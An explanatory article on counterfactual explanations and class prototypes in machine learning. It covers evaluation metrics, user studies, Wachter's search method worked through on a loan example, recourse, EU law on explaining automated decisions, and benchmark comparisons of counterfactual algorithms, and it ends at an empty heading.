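# Counterfactual explanations and class prototypes: explaining a model by showing data points, and when it works

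## What it means to explain a prediction by showing a data point

A machine learning model is a program that turns an input into a prediction, using a rule learned from past cases. Each input is a data point, such as a loan application, a photograph or a film review. A data point consists of features, which are single measured values. In tabular data, each row is a data point and each column is a feature. The row for a loan application might hold the applicant's income, age and number of credit cards. In a photograph, the features are the pixels. Many models are classifiers, which assign each data point to a class such as "approve" or "refuse". A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another.

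People often want to know why a model made a prediction. The learned rule is usually no help, because a neural network may do millions of multiplications to reach a single answer. Interpretation methods give a shorter explanation. Many score each feature, while counterfactual explanations and class prototypes show a data point instead.

A counterfactual explanation is a data point close to the original one for which the model gives a different, specified prediction. Dandl and Molnar's textbook chapter gives the example of a bank's software rejecting Peter's loan application. The software would approve the same application if Peter earned 10,000 more a year, so the application with that higher income is the counterfactual. An algorithm finds it by searching for the smallest change that leads to approval.

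A class prototype is a data point that stands for a class as the data or the model represents it. If a model sorts photographs of dogs by breed, the prototype for "beagle" might be a well-lit side view of an ordinary beagle, which an algorithm picked because it resembles many other pictures in the class. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complicated collection of data. They add criticisms, which are real data points that the chosen prototypes represent badly. For the beagle class, a criticism might be a picture of a beagle in a raincoat.

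Peter's counterfactual is a local explanation. It explains one prediction, so an applicant with a different job and different debts can conclude little from it. The beagle prototype is a global explanation, which describes a class but doesn't explain why the model put a particular photograph in it. The prototype may not even describe the model. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) points out that most methods select prototypes without using the model, and that such prototypes only give an overview of the dataset.

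The algorithm can invent the data point it shows, such as Peter's second application, or choose a real one from existing data. WhatIf, a method described in *counterfactuals*, a paper on the software package of that name (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025), returns the most similar real data point with a different predicted class. A real data point is realistic by definition, but the nearest real applicant with an approved loan may differ from Peter in a dozen ways. An invented applicant can differ in income alone, but Poché and colleagues judged that generating methods could not guarantee realistic examples for most data with very many features. Image generators have improved since 2023, however.

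### Molnar's claim about images, texts and tables

In the section *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* of an earlier edition of his widely used textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar sorted methods by the kind of result they return. He put counterfactual explanations and prototypes of predicted classes in the "data point" group. He wrote that methods that output new data points are useful only if people can interpret the data points themselves. He thought this was usually true of images and texts, but less often of tables with hundreds of features per row.

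His reason is that images and text have a structure that a row in a wide table lacks. Neighbouring pixels form the edges and surfaces that make up a dog, and a viewer recognises the dog without inspecting individual pixels. Words in a review get much of their meaning from the words around them. In a wide table, column 212 might hold the months since the last change of address and column 213 a code for the sales channel, so a reader has to take in each value separately and know what the column means and what counts as high.

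Molnar also grants that tables work well when each row has only a handful of features, or when a row can be summarised well. So the claim is more about rows with many features and little structure than about tables. Peter's application, with its income, age and credit cards, has few enough features to work well.

Research on counterfactuals has nevertheless concentrated on tabular data, with little work on text, vision and audio, according to *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich. This may be partly because a program can change a number in a column more easily than a face in a photograph. But tables may also have an advantage that Molnar's sentence leaves out, since a change in a named column is easy to state.

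The third edition, which Molnar announced in his newsletter *Mindful Modeler* on 13 March 2025, has a new chapter, *Methods Overview*, with no "data point" group. Molnar now puts counterfactual explanations under local methods, next to methods that score features, and prototypes and criticisms under global methods. He neither repeats nor withdraws the older claim there, and the regrouping is not evidence against it. His description of the counterfactual method has changed, though, from finding a similar data point to examining which features would have to change.

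### What a reader has to interpret

Those two descriptions correspond to two ways of presenting the same result. Dandl and Molnar note that one can report the whole counterfactual or only the features that differ from the original. The shorter report is a list of changes, and it takes the reader much less effort to interpret. So before asking whether people can interpret a data point, it helps to specify whether they have to interpret the whole data point, the difference between two data points, or the relation between the example and the model's rule.

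If a loan application has 300 columns, a counterfactual printed in full is unreadable, and Molnar's objection fully applies. The list of changes may be only one line long, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. But the predicted approval holds only if the other 299 values, which the reader no longer sees, stay the same. Dandl and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat such counterfactuals as advice. In real life, a higher income tends to come with a new position, more experience and a higher age, and the model may respond to those too.

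With photographs, the problem is the reverse of the one with the loan: the reader can interpret each data point but not the difference between them. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a beagle, and an algorithm changes the model's prediction to "basset hound" by shifting thousands of pixel values very slightly. The two pictures look the same. A list of the changes would be accurate but useless, because single pixels have no names that mean anything to a person.

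A reader can also understand both of these and still be wrong about the model. Poché and colleagues give the example of two items that are red and round. A person who learns that the model treats them as similar may conclude that colour matters when the model relied on shape, and the pictures do not correct the mistake. The problem is worse when the model compares items by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to represent an image or text, so that similar items lie close together. The picture does not show which of its aspects those numbers capture. Microsoft's design guidance on explaining by example lists similarity criteria that mean nothing to users as a common pitfall.

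In the third edition, Molnar takes a more favorable view of a related case, a classifier that gives each image the most common class among the images most similar to it. He writes that showing those images fully explains a prediction. This is right as an account of the computation, provided the viewer also knows how the classifier measures similarity. Otherwise, the viewer can't tell whether the classifier matched the images by color, shape or something else.

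Loan rows do better in this respect, because a list of changes shows which feature made the difference, but they don't fully explain the prediction either. Peter would get the loan if his income were 10,000 higher. Dandl and Molnar suggest he would also get it if he had fewer credit cards and hadn't defaulted five years ago. Both statements can be true, and each describes only one point on the other side of the decision boundary. Someone who reads only the first might think the credit cards are irrelevant.

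Molnar's requirement applies to the whole data point. Prototypes in a wide table have to meet it because they are usually shown without a second row for comparison. Counterfactuals in the same table may not have to meet it if the list of changes is short. For images, meeting the requirement is not enough.

### Four properties of a counterfactual

Researchers judge counterfactuals by properties that a computer can check without asking anybody. Dandl and colleagues define the four that matter most here.

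A proposed counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's prediction as required. Search algorithms often fail to find valid counterfactuals. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, ran a published method on three tables with 13 to 22 features each. It found valid counterfactuals for less than half of the cases in each table: 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in the obesity table, and 25 of 60 people in the heart disease table.

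Proximity is how small the total change from the original to the counterfactual is, under a stated distance. A common choice for tables that mix numbers and categories is the Gower distance:

$$d(x, x^\star) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta(x_j, x_j^\star)$$

Here $x^\star$ is the original, $x$ is the counterfactual and $p$ is the number of features. For a numerical feature, $\delta$ is the size of the change divided by the range of that feature in the data. For a categorical feature, $\delta$ is 1 if the value differs and 0 otherwise.

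Sparsity is how few features the counterfactual changes, usually measured by counting them. To see how this differs from proximity, suppose an applicant has four features and incomes in the data span 100,000. Raising the applicant's income from 30,000 to 45,000 contributes 0.15, which is divided by the number of features to give a distance of 0.0375. Changing the job category from "unskilled" to "skilled" contributes 1, which gives a distance of 0.25. Both counterfactuals change one feature, so they are equally sparse, but by this distance the second is more than six times as far away. The formula does not measure whether a new job is six times as hard to get as a 50% raise.

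A counterfactual is plausible if it looks like a data point that could occur. Dandl and Molnar give the example of a flat with 10 rooms and 20 square metres, which is implausible because each value is possible but the combination is absurd. The standard check measures how far the counterfactual lies from its nearest neighbours in the real data.

Dandl and colleagues observe that a sparse counterfactual also tends to be close to the original data point, but a closer counterfactual is less likely to be valid, because nearly identical data points tend to get nearly identical predictions.

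It is less clear that people care about the same things. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 participants to rate 85 of their counterfactuals on questions such as whether the explanation was understandable and satisfying, then compared the ratings with seven computed measures, including sparsity and proximity. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so moderate ones may exist. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd-workers preferred the counterfactual selected by proximity in 63.81% of cases. Both studies compare the computed measures with what people like, so neither establishes whether a close and sparse counterfactual teaches people more about the model.

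### Testing what people learn

A simulation test addresses that question directly by having people predict a model's output with and without explanations. If the explanations improve their predictions, people have learned something about how the model behaves.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out two forms of the test. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 data points with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new ones. They then studied the same 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the new ones. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw a data point, the model's prediction for it, and an altered version of the data point. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Counterfactual simulation can test any kind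 of explanation, not only counterfactual ones. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to test explanations of language models' outputs.

Small design choices can make the results meaningless. Some explanations reveal the model's output, so in the forward test Hase and Bansal asked participants to predict the model's output on different data points from the ones explained. They also included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, because otherwise a participant could score well by answering the task correctly, without knowing anything about the model.

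Many studies ask people whether they like an explanation, which is much easier than testing whether they can predict the model's output. But people can feel that they understand the model without having learned anything, and a rating can't be checked for correctness the way a prediction can be checked against the model's actual output.

People can prefer one kind of explanation to another even when it doesn't help them predict the model any better. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) gave 127 volunteers a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, from five features such as body weight and units drunk. Some participants read counterfactuals ("if John had drunk 3 units instead of 5"), others read causal explanations ("because he drank 5 units"), and a control group read only the outcome. All of them then predicted the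 app's verdict on new people, without explanations. Those who had read counterfactuals predicted better than the control group but no better than those who had read causal explanations. Yet they were more satisfied with their explanations, and trusted them more, than the causal group.

Hase and Bansal tested in their own experiment whether participants' ratings of explanations were linked to how accurately they predicted the model's output. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind a prediction. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with anything from a 2.9 percentage point fall to a 5.2 point rise in a participant's chance of predicting correctly. The range for tabular data was almost the same. They found no evidence of a link, though they acknowledge that these ranges don't rule out a modest one.

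Simulation tests also have a weakness, because people rarely need to predict a model's output in practice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals with a simulated AI's explanation of its verdict on the fat content. The explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of recognised ingredients. When 183 people had to predict the AI's verdict, they were right 64% of the time with either kind, and most preferred the photographs. In a second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the help of the AI's recommendation, and most of the 65 who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists. But when the recommendation was wrong, they reached the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% with lists.

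People thus preferred the explanation that served them worse, and the simulation test had shown no difference between the photographs and the lists. But that test was lenient, because participants could see the explanation for a meal while predicting the verdict on it. Hase and Bansal deliberately avoided this, and a stricter test might have shown a difference.

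## Counterfactuals for a refused loan in a table with few columns

A loan application with three features is an easy case by Molnar's standard, because the applicant can read the whole row at a glance and knows what each column means. Suppose a bank computes the following score, with income and debt in thousands, and approves the loan if the score is at least 0:

$$f(x) = 0.1\cdot\text{income} + 0.4\cdot\text{years employed} - 0.2\cdot\text{debt} - 4$$

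One applicant has an income of 30, has spent 2 years in her current job and owes 10. Her score is 3 + 0.8 − 2 − 4 = −2.2, so the bank refuses. Many other applications would have passed, and a counterfactual method has to pick one of them.

### How the search works

The best-known method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Programmers normally train a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its predictions fit. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the data point, looking for the one that solves

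$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original application, $x'$ is the candidate counterfactual and $y'$ is the desired prediction. The first term is the squared gap between the model's prediction for the candidate and $y'$. The second is the distance between the candidate and the original. Leaving the application unchanged makes the distance zero but doesn't reduce the gap, so the search has to balance the two terms, and λ sets how heavily the gap counts.

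For the distance, they suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features (the L1 distance, also called the Manhattan distance) after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD of income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200, the median is 30, the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170, and the MAD is 10. The income of 200 hardly affects the MAD, but it raises the standard deviation to about 69 and the range, by which the Gower distance would divide, to 180.

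Suppose the MADs are 10 for income, 2 for years employed and 6 for debt, and the target is a score of 0. If λ is 0.1, the best solution is to change nothing, because any change increases the distance by more than it reduces the first term. With λ at 1, the best solution lowers the debt to about 1.1, which gives a score of −0.42. With λ at 10, it lowers the debt to 0 and raises the income to 31.5, for a score of −0.05. As λ grows further, the solution approaches an income of 32 and no debt, where the score is exactly 0.

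In practice, Wachter and colleagues increase λ step by step until the prediction is close enough to the target. If a bank approves only scores of 0 or above, a score of −0.05 can be close enough to the target and still be a refusal. The programmer can aim slightly above 0 or check the decision before showing the result.

The search also needs limits on the feature values. The formula allows negative debt, and a debt of −1 would be the closest solution, at a distance of 1.83.

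### The closest answer and the sparsest answer

If debt can't go below 0, the closest counterfactual is easy to find by hand. A change of one unit of distance adds 1.2 points to the score when it reduces debt, 1 point when it raises income and 0.8 when it adds years employed. So the search starts with the debt. Clearing it adds 2 points at a distance of 10/6, or about 1.67. Raising income by 2 adds the missing 0.2 points at a distance of 0.2.

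| Application | Income | Years employed | Debt | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As refused | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt cleared, slightly higher income | 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.87 |
| Some debt repaid, higher income | 40 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Higher income only | 52 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Longer employment only | 30 | 7.5 | 10 | 1 | 2.75 |

The closest counterfactual changes two features, while the sparsest ones change only one but lie further away. All four are valid, and there are infinitely many more, because every point on the decision boundary scores exactly 0. An applicant who hears only about the income of 52 may not learn that clearing her debt would have brought her within 0.2 points of approval.

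L1 distance tends to give sparse answers because each unit of change in a feature adds the same amount to the distance, however much that feature has already changed. The search therefore starts with the feature that brings the application closest to approval for the distance added, and changes another only when that one can go no further. Squared distance adds almost nothing for the first small change in each feature, so the search changes every feature a little. With squared changes and the same MADs, the closest approved application would have an income of 37.1, 3.1 years employed and a debt of 4.9, which is harder to explain.

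The ranking also depends on the bank's other customers. If their incomes varied more and the MAD of income were 20, raising income to 52 would be a distance of only 1.1, making it both the closest and one of the sparsest answers, even though the applicant and the model were the same. How widely incomes vary among customers has little to do with how hard it is for one of them to earn more. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticise the assumption that the spread of values in the training data is enough to make different features comparable.

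Wachter and colleagues recommend showing people several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change, rather than assuming the closest is always best. Finding several takes little extra computation. The search already starts from several random points because a neural network's loss can have many local minima (solutions better than any nearby, but not necessarily the best overall), and these different minima can serve as alternative counterfactuals. With three features, a short table like the one above covers the main options, but hundreds of columns would allow far too many combinations to list this way.

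### Law students and diabetes risk

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on two small tables of real data. The first was a simplified law-school dataset with three features: race, grade average before law school and entrance exam score. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades, scaled so that 0 was the average. For each of five students, they then asked what would have to change for the prediction to be 0.

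Their first attempt used plain squared distances and returned impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −0.4, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for black. They fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, then keeping the closer result. But the grade averages were then absurd, with one student needing −1.6 and another 8.4. An unscaled distance treats one grade point as equal to one exam point, though exam scores vary far more. Dividing the difference in each feature by that feature's spread fixed this, and with the MAD-weighted L1 distance the grade averages did not change.

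The final lists of changes are short. The first student, whose predicted grade was above average, would get an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0 instead of 39.0. The third would get an average prediction if their exam score were 33.5 instead of 28.0 and they were "white". The counterfactuals changed race for both black students in the sample and for none of the white students.

No student can use that as advice, but it shows that the network's prediction depended on race, which a student could raise in a complaint. Wachter and colleagues note that such a dependence doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination. But the white students' counterfactuals mention only the exam, so a white student who saw nothing else would have no reason to suspect that the model used race.

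The second table had eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, which a network used to predict diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage. Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, this time keeping every feature within the range seen in the data. One woman would have scored 0.5 with a two-hour insulin level of 154.3, and another with a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5.

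The counterfactuals again changed only one or two features, so the list of changes was short even with eight columns. But the sentences leave out the woman's present insulin level, so she can't tell whether 154.3 is higher or lower than her own, or by how much, though a doctor with her file open could. A list of changes needs both the current and the proposed value, and Wachter and colleagues give both in a loan example elsewhere in the paper. They did not test any of these sentences on readers.

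### What people learn from counterfactuals in small tables

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, tested in an online game whether people can use such information. Players feed a herd of aliens by choosing 0 to 6 leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree predicts from those five numbers how much the herd will grow or shrink. Players have no prior beliefs about what aliens eat, so what they know at the end comes from the game. Everyone played 12 rounds and saw a summary of their choices after every second round. Half also saw a counterfactual for each choice, which was a similar meal that would have produced a better result.

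In the first experiment, with 39 players in the analysis, the rule involved three plants. More leaves of one plant helped (up to five), but only if the meal had one or two leaves of a second plant and at least four of a third. By round 12, no player without counterfactuals had a herd larger than two, the minimum the game allowed. Players with counterfactuals improved steadily and were significantly ahead from round 9 onwards. They also did better when asked which plants mattered, getting 3.0 out of 5 right, compared with 1.9 for players without counterfactuals.

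A second experiment with 43 players used a simpler rule with two plants. Some players now improved without counterfactuals, but the group that had them was significantly ahead from round 5. The groups no longer differed overall in recognising which plants mattered, though everyone with counterfactuals recognised the most important plant, compared with 57% of the others.

Herd size can overstate players' understanding, because they can do well just by copying the suggested meal into the next round. The survey answers are better evidence of understanding, and they clearly favour counterfactuals only for the harder rule. Still, copying a suggestion that works is roughly what a refused applicant would like to do.

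*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) used the same game to compare two kinds of counterfactual. One group of players saw the closest meal with a better result. The other saw only meals that appeared in the training data, a common way to keep counterfactuals plausible. Researchers often want this constraint because the closest counterfactual can be an adversarial example, a change too slight for a person to notice that still flips the prediction. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible meals to teach players more, but among the 74 players they analysed, those who saw the closest meals built larger herds, though the difference was significant only in the last two rounds. The two groups rated their explanations as equally helpful and did about equally well at naming the plants that mattered.

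A likely reason is that plausible meals differed from the player's own choice in more ways, so it was harder to see which difference had mattered. Plausibility may also help little when nobody knows what a normal alien diet looks like. Loan applicants know what normal incomes and debts look like, so the result may not apply to them.

The results of Warren, Keane and Byrne's drink-driving experiment, which used five features, were much less impressive. Averaged over both halves of the experiment, participants who read counterfactuals predicted the app's verdict correctly 63.6% of the time, against 61.4% for those who read causal explanations and 59.0% for those who read only the outcome. Someone guessing between "over the limit" and "under the limit" would be right about 50% of the time. So reading 40 counterfactuals, each with feedback on the participant's own prediction, improved accuracy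 by less than five percentage points over reading no explanation.

The two results probably differ because of the tasks. In the alien game, each counterfactual improved on the player's last choice, and the player could try it out at once. The drink-driving participants had to apply what they had read about John to Mary, who weighed less and had started drinking earlier. John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5, but the number for Mary may be different. Kuhl and colleagues also credit the interactive design of their game for its success, since earlier studies with a separate learning phase had found no benefit from counterfactuals.

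Warren and colleagues also compared categorical and continuous features. Two of the five features were categorical (gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty) and three were continuous (units drunk, body weight and duration of drinking). Participants predicted more accurately when the question directed them to a categorical feature, especially gender. They improved from the first half to the second with the categorical features but not with the continuous ones. This happened in all three groups, so the improvement seems to have come from practice rather than the explanations. The number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature. In the materials, duration of drinking had 60 values, weight had 36, and the categorical features had two each.

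Current methods for generating counterfactuals ignore this difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that people might understand "change your credit score from bad to good" better than "increase your credit score from 3.4 to 4.6". All three features in the loan example are continuous, so this evidence suggests they are harder to understand. A bank could group incomes into bands, but then the applicant wouldn't know the exact income she needs.

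### When the applicant tries to follow the advice

Suppose the applicant follows the sparsest answer by finding a new job that pays 52. Her years in the current job drop from 2 to 0. Her new score is 5.2 + 0 − 2 − 4 = −0.8, so the bank refuses her again; she would have needed a new job that paid 60.

This is the central objection of Barocas and colleagues, who use the same two features, income and length of employment. One action a person takes often changes several values in the row. This can also help the applicant. If she stays in her job and gets a raise of 2 each year, both features improve, and she qualifies after about 3 years and 8 months instead of the 5.5 years in the table.

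The MAD-weighted distance also ignores how long a change takes. Clearing a debt of 10 on an income of 30 may take years, while changing jobs may take weeks. An applicant who needs the money now would get the same advice as an otherwise identical applicant who can wait. Barocas and colleagues add that such advice assumes a stable model. If an applicant is told to come back in 5.5 years, the bank will probably be using a different model by then.

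Researchers on recourse, a person's ability to get an unfavourable decision changed, respond by proposing to search over actions instead of feature values. This approach, called causal recourse, uses a causal model of how each action affects all the features. "Take a new job" sets the years to 0 and the income to the new salary, and "stay for a year" adds 1 to the years and 2 to the income. The program then looks for the easiest action that would get the loan approved. For our applicant, it would return "find a job that pays at least 60" or "stay for 3 years and 8 months", and both would work if the causal model is right.

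That condition is hard to meet. The raise of 2 a year is a guess about one person's career, and any error in it carries over into the advice. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out of their method because an accurate one is difficult to build and to explain to a lay audience. Barocas and colleagues note that the bank needs to know much more about the applicant's life to give advice that suits her, so she has to give up privacy to get help that is meant to increase her autonomy.

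Some uses of a counterfactual do not require a causal model, however. Suppose the applicant earns 52 but the bank mistakenly recorded 30. The statement "with an income of 52, we would have approved your loan" shows her that the bank refused the loan because of the error. Correcting the error changes only her recorded income, as the counterfactual assumes. Wachter and colleagues had this use in mind when they treated the features as independent. The objection therefore applies to counterfactuals used as advice, but the entries in the table above remain true as statements about what the model would have done with a different row.

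### What European law asks of the bank

Lenders in the United States have long had to give reasons when they refuse a loan, and in practice they give up to four. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of some group of other applicants. The applicant is then given a reason such as "length of employment", but isn't told in which direction or by how much it would need to change.

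In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but suggested that companies could provide counterfactuals anyway. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that Article 15 does give people a right to an explanation.

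The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her little about how it had reached its score, claiming that this was a trade secret. The score it did disclose suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

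The Court ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. A trade secret doesn't justify a blanket refusal. If the agency believes the information is protected, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

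Paragraph 62 of the judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union wrote there that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice thus named one acceptable way to explain and left the decision to the national court. It did not oblige companies to provide counterfactuals, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention varying the data.

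The judgment doesn't settle how many variations would be enough. "With an income of 52, we would have approved your loan" is short and clear, but it leaves out that the bank also used debt and years of employment. A bank that sent only this sentence would risk failing the requirement that people understand which of their data went into the decision. Sending all four alternatives from the table would be safer, and with three features they still fit in a short letter.

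## Counterfactuals in tables with many columns

Suppose the bank in the loan example uses 200 features instead of three. It standardises each one, rescaling it to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and gives each a weight of 0.1 in the score. An applicant's score is 2 points short of approval.

In straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the closest approved application raises all 200 features by 0.1 standard deviations. Each change adds 0.01 to the score, for a total of exactly 2. The bank can't shorten this list of changes, because omitting any one would leave the score 0.01 too low.

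Shorter lists need larger changes. If no feature can move by more than 2 standard deviations, each can add at most 0.2 points, so at least 10 features have to change. Any 10 will do, since they all have the same weight, and the number of ways to choose them is

$$\binom{200}{10}\approx 2.2\times 10^{16}$$

A list of ten changes fits on a page, but the bank could send 20 applicants with identical rows 20 valid lists that have no feature in common. Each applicant would probably conclude that the ten features on her list were the ones that had counted against her.

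The shorter list isn't clearly better, either. By L1 distance the two counterfactuals are equally far away, since 200 changes of 0.1 and 10 changes of 2 both add up to 20. By Euclidean distance the one with ten changes is about 4.5 times as far away, and it is also much less plausible. Suppose the features are independent and each follows a bell curve, and the applicant is average on all of them. About one person in 44 is at least 2 standard deviations above her on any given feature, but fewer than one in 10¹⁶ is that far above her on ten given features at once. The unreadable list of 200 is closer to describing approved applicants, who are typically a little better than her on many features.

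If one feature instead has a weight of 2 and the other 199 have a weight of 0.005 each, the table is just as wide, but raising the first feature by 1 standard deviation is enough for approval, and the list of changes has one line. The closest approved point in Euclidean distance still differs from the original in every feature, but in 199 of them the difference is only 0.0025 standard deviations. A program can undo those 199 changes and make up for them by increasing the first feature's change from 0.999 to 1 standard deviation.

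Counterfactuals can be very short even in a wide table if the model relies mainly on a few columns. Whether people see short ones also depends on the algorithm that generates them.

### How many features real algorithms change

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, ran three well-known methods on 21 public tables with 7 to 60 features. For each table, they trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a small neural network. They used every method to explain the same 3,755 predictions of each kind of model.

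One of the methods was Wachter and colleagues' search for the counterfactual with the smallest weighted distance from the original. Another, Growing Spheres, draws random points in wider and wider shells around the original until one gets a different prediction, then undoes the changes that weren't needed to get it. The third was a version of DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) that samples random changes, then moves the changed values back towards the original as far as possible without losing the new prediction.

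The table below gives the average number of features that the valid counterfactuals changed. The number before the slash is for the trees, and the number after it is for the neural network.

| Table | Features | DiCE | Growing Spheres | Wachter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| appendicitis | 7 | 2.3 / 2.0 | 2.8 / 5.4 | 6.9 / 6.7 |
| ecoli | 7 | 1.5 / 1.3 | 2.6 / 4.5 | 5.2 / 4.3 |
| glass2 | 9 | 1.8 / 1.7 | 2.1 / 5.7 | 7.6 / 7.6 |
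| shuttle | 9 | 1.3 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 5.5 | 6.3 / 6.4 |
| threeOf9 | 9 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 1.6 | 9.0 / 8.1 |
| vowel | 13 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 2.8 / 6.5 | 11.4 / 11.2 |
| wine-recognition | 13 | 1.7 / 1.8 | 1.8 / 9.1 | 12.4 / 12.0 |
| pendigits | 16 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 4.1 / 8.3 | 13.6 / 13.5 |
| zoo | 16 | 1.2 / 1.6 | 1.0 / 5.7 | 3.9 / 4.0 |
| segmentation | 19 | 1.4 / 1.2 | 2.4 / 8.1 | 15.4 / 15.4 |
| twonorm | 20 | 2.7 / 2.1 | 7.9 / 14.6 | 19.0 / 18.9 |
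| ann-thyroid | 21 | 1.6 / 1.2 | 1.3 / 1.9 | 6.3 / 6.2 |
| wdbc | 30 | 3.7 / 2.0 | 5.7 / 13.6 | 29.3 / 29.3 |
| wpbc | 33 | 3.6 / 1.7 | 5.5 / 14.6 | 32.2 / 32.2 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 2.3 / 2.2 | 4.5 / 14.0 | 30.2 / 29.9 |
| texture | 40 | 1.4 / 1.1 | 4.7 / 13.7 | 37.0 / 36.9 |
| biodegradation | 41 | 3.6 / 1.7 | 4.5 / 10.1 | 22.8 / 22.6 |
| divorce | 54 | 5.6 / 11.7 | 3.8 / 21.7 | 45.6 / 46.7 |
| spambase | 57 | 2.4 / 1.6 | 4.2 / 9.6 | 16.8 / 16.6 |
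| promoters | 58 | 1.4 / 4.2 | 1.0 / 15.9 | 40.7 / 40.4 |
| sonar | 60 | 4.6 / 2.7 | 4.7 / 20.0 | 59.4 / 59.4 |

The number of features DiCE changes grows little as tables get wider. It changed fewer than five features on average in every table except divorce, and only one or two in texture, which has 40 columns. Wachter's method changed nearly every feature in most of the wide tables.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Wachter's method, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out, because the method minimises the total distance and not the number of changes. In the loan example, the same kind of distance did favour short lists of changes. But the implementation tested here starts from a real row that already has the desired prediction, and nearly every value in that row may differ from the original. A numerical search that moves those values back will rarely hit the original numbers exactly,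 and even a leftover difference of 0.0001 is counted as a change. Many of the 59 changes in the sonar table may be too small to matter. A bank could shorten such a list by rounding the values, but it would have to check that the rounded version still gets the desired prediction.

The promoters table shows how much of a long counterfactual can be irrelevant. Its XGBoost model uses only one of the 58 features, so there is always a counterfactual that changes only that feature, and Growing Spheres always found it. Wachter's method changed 40.7 features on average, and nearly 40 of those changes can't have affected the prediction. The single-feature counterfactual is also useful to the people who built the model. The model got every test case right from one column, which is suspicious, so they would want to check that the column doesn't give away the answer, as a record number sometimes does.

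The neural network for the same table has no such shortcut, and DiCE had to change an average of 4.2 features. The difference between the models is larger in the divorce table. The trees use 14 of its 54 features, and DiCE changed an average of 5.6 features for the trees and 11.7 for the network.

One can check such lists for superfluous features by comparing them with the lists from Ignatiev and colleagues' own method. It uses a solver, a program that can prove whether a data point with certain properties exists. The method starts with every feature free to change. It then takes the features one at a time and uses the solver to check whether the prediction could still change if that feature kept its original value. If so, the feature stays locked from then on. The features that are still free at the end form the final list. Each of them is necessary, because if it kept its original value,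 no new values for the others on the list would change the prediction.

These lists averaged 2.0 features for the trees and 2.1 for the networks, and at least half had only one feature. For the divorce network, however, they averaged 10.8. That suggests the network spreads its weight over many of the 54 columns, much like the bank with 200 equal weights. The length doesn't prove this, because even when no feature can be removed from a list, there may be a shorter list of quite different features. For the promoters network, the solver's lists averaged 6.1 features, two more than DiCE's.

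### Removing needless changes

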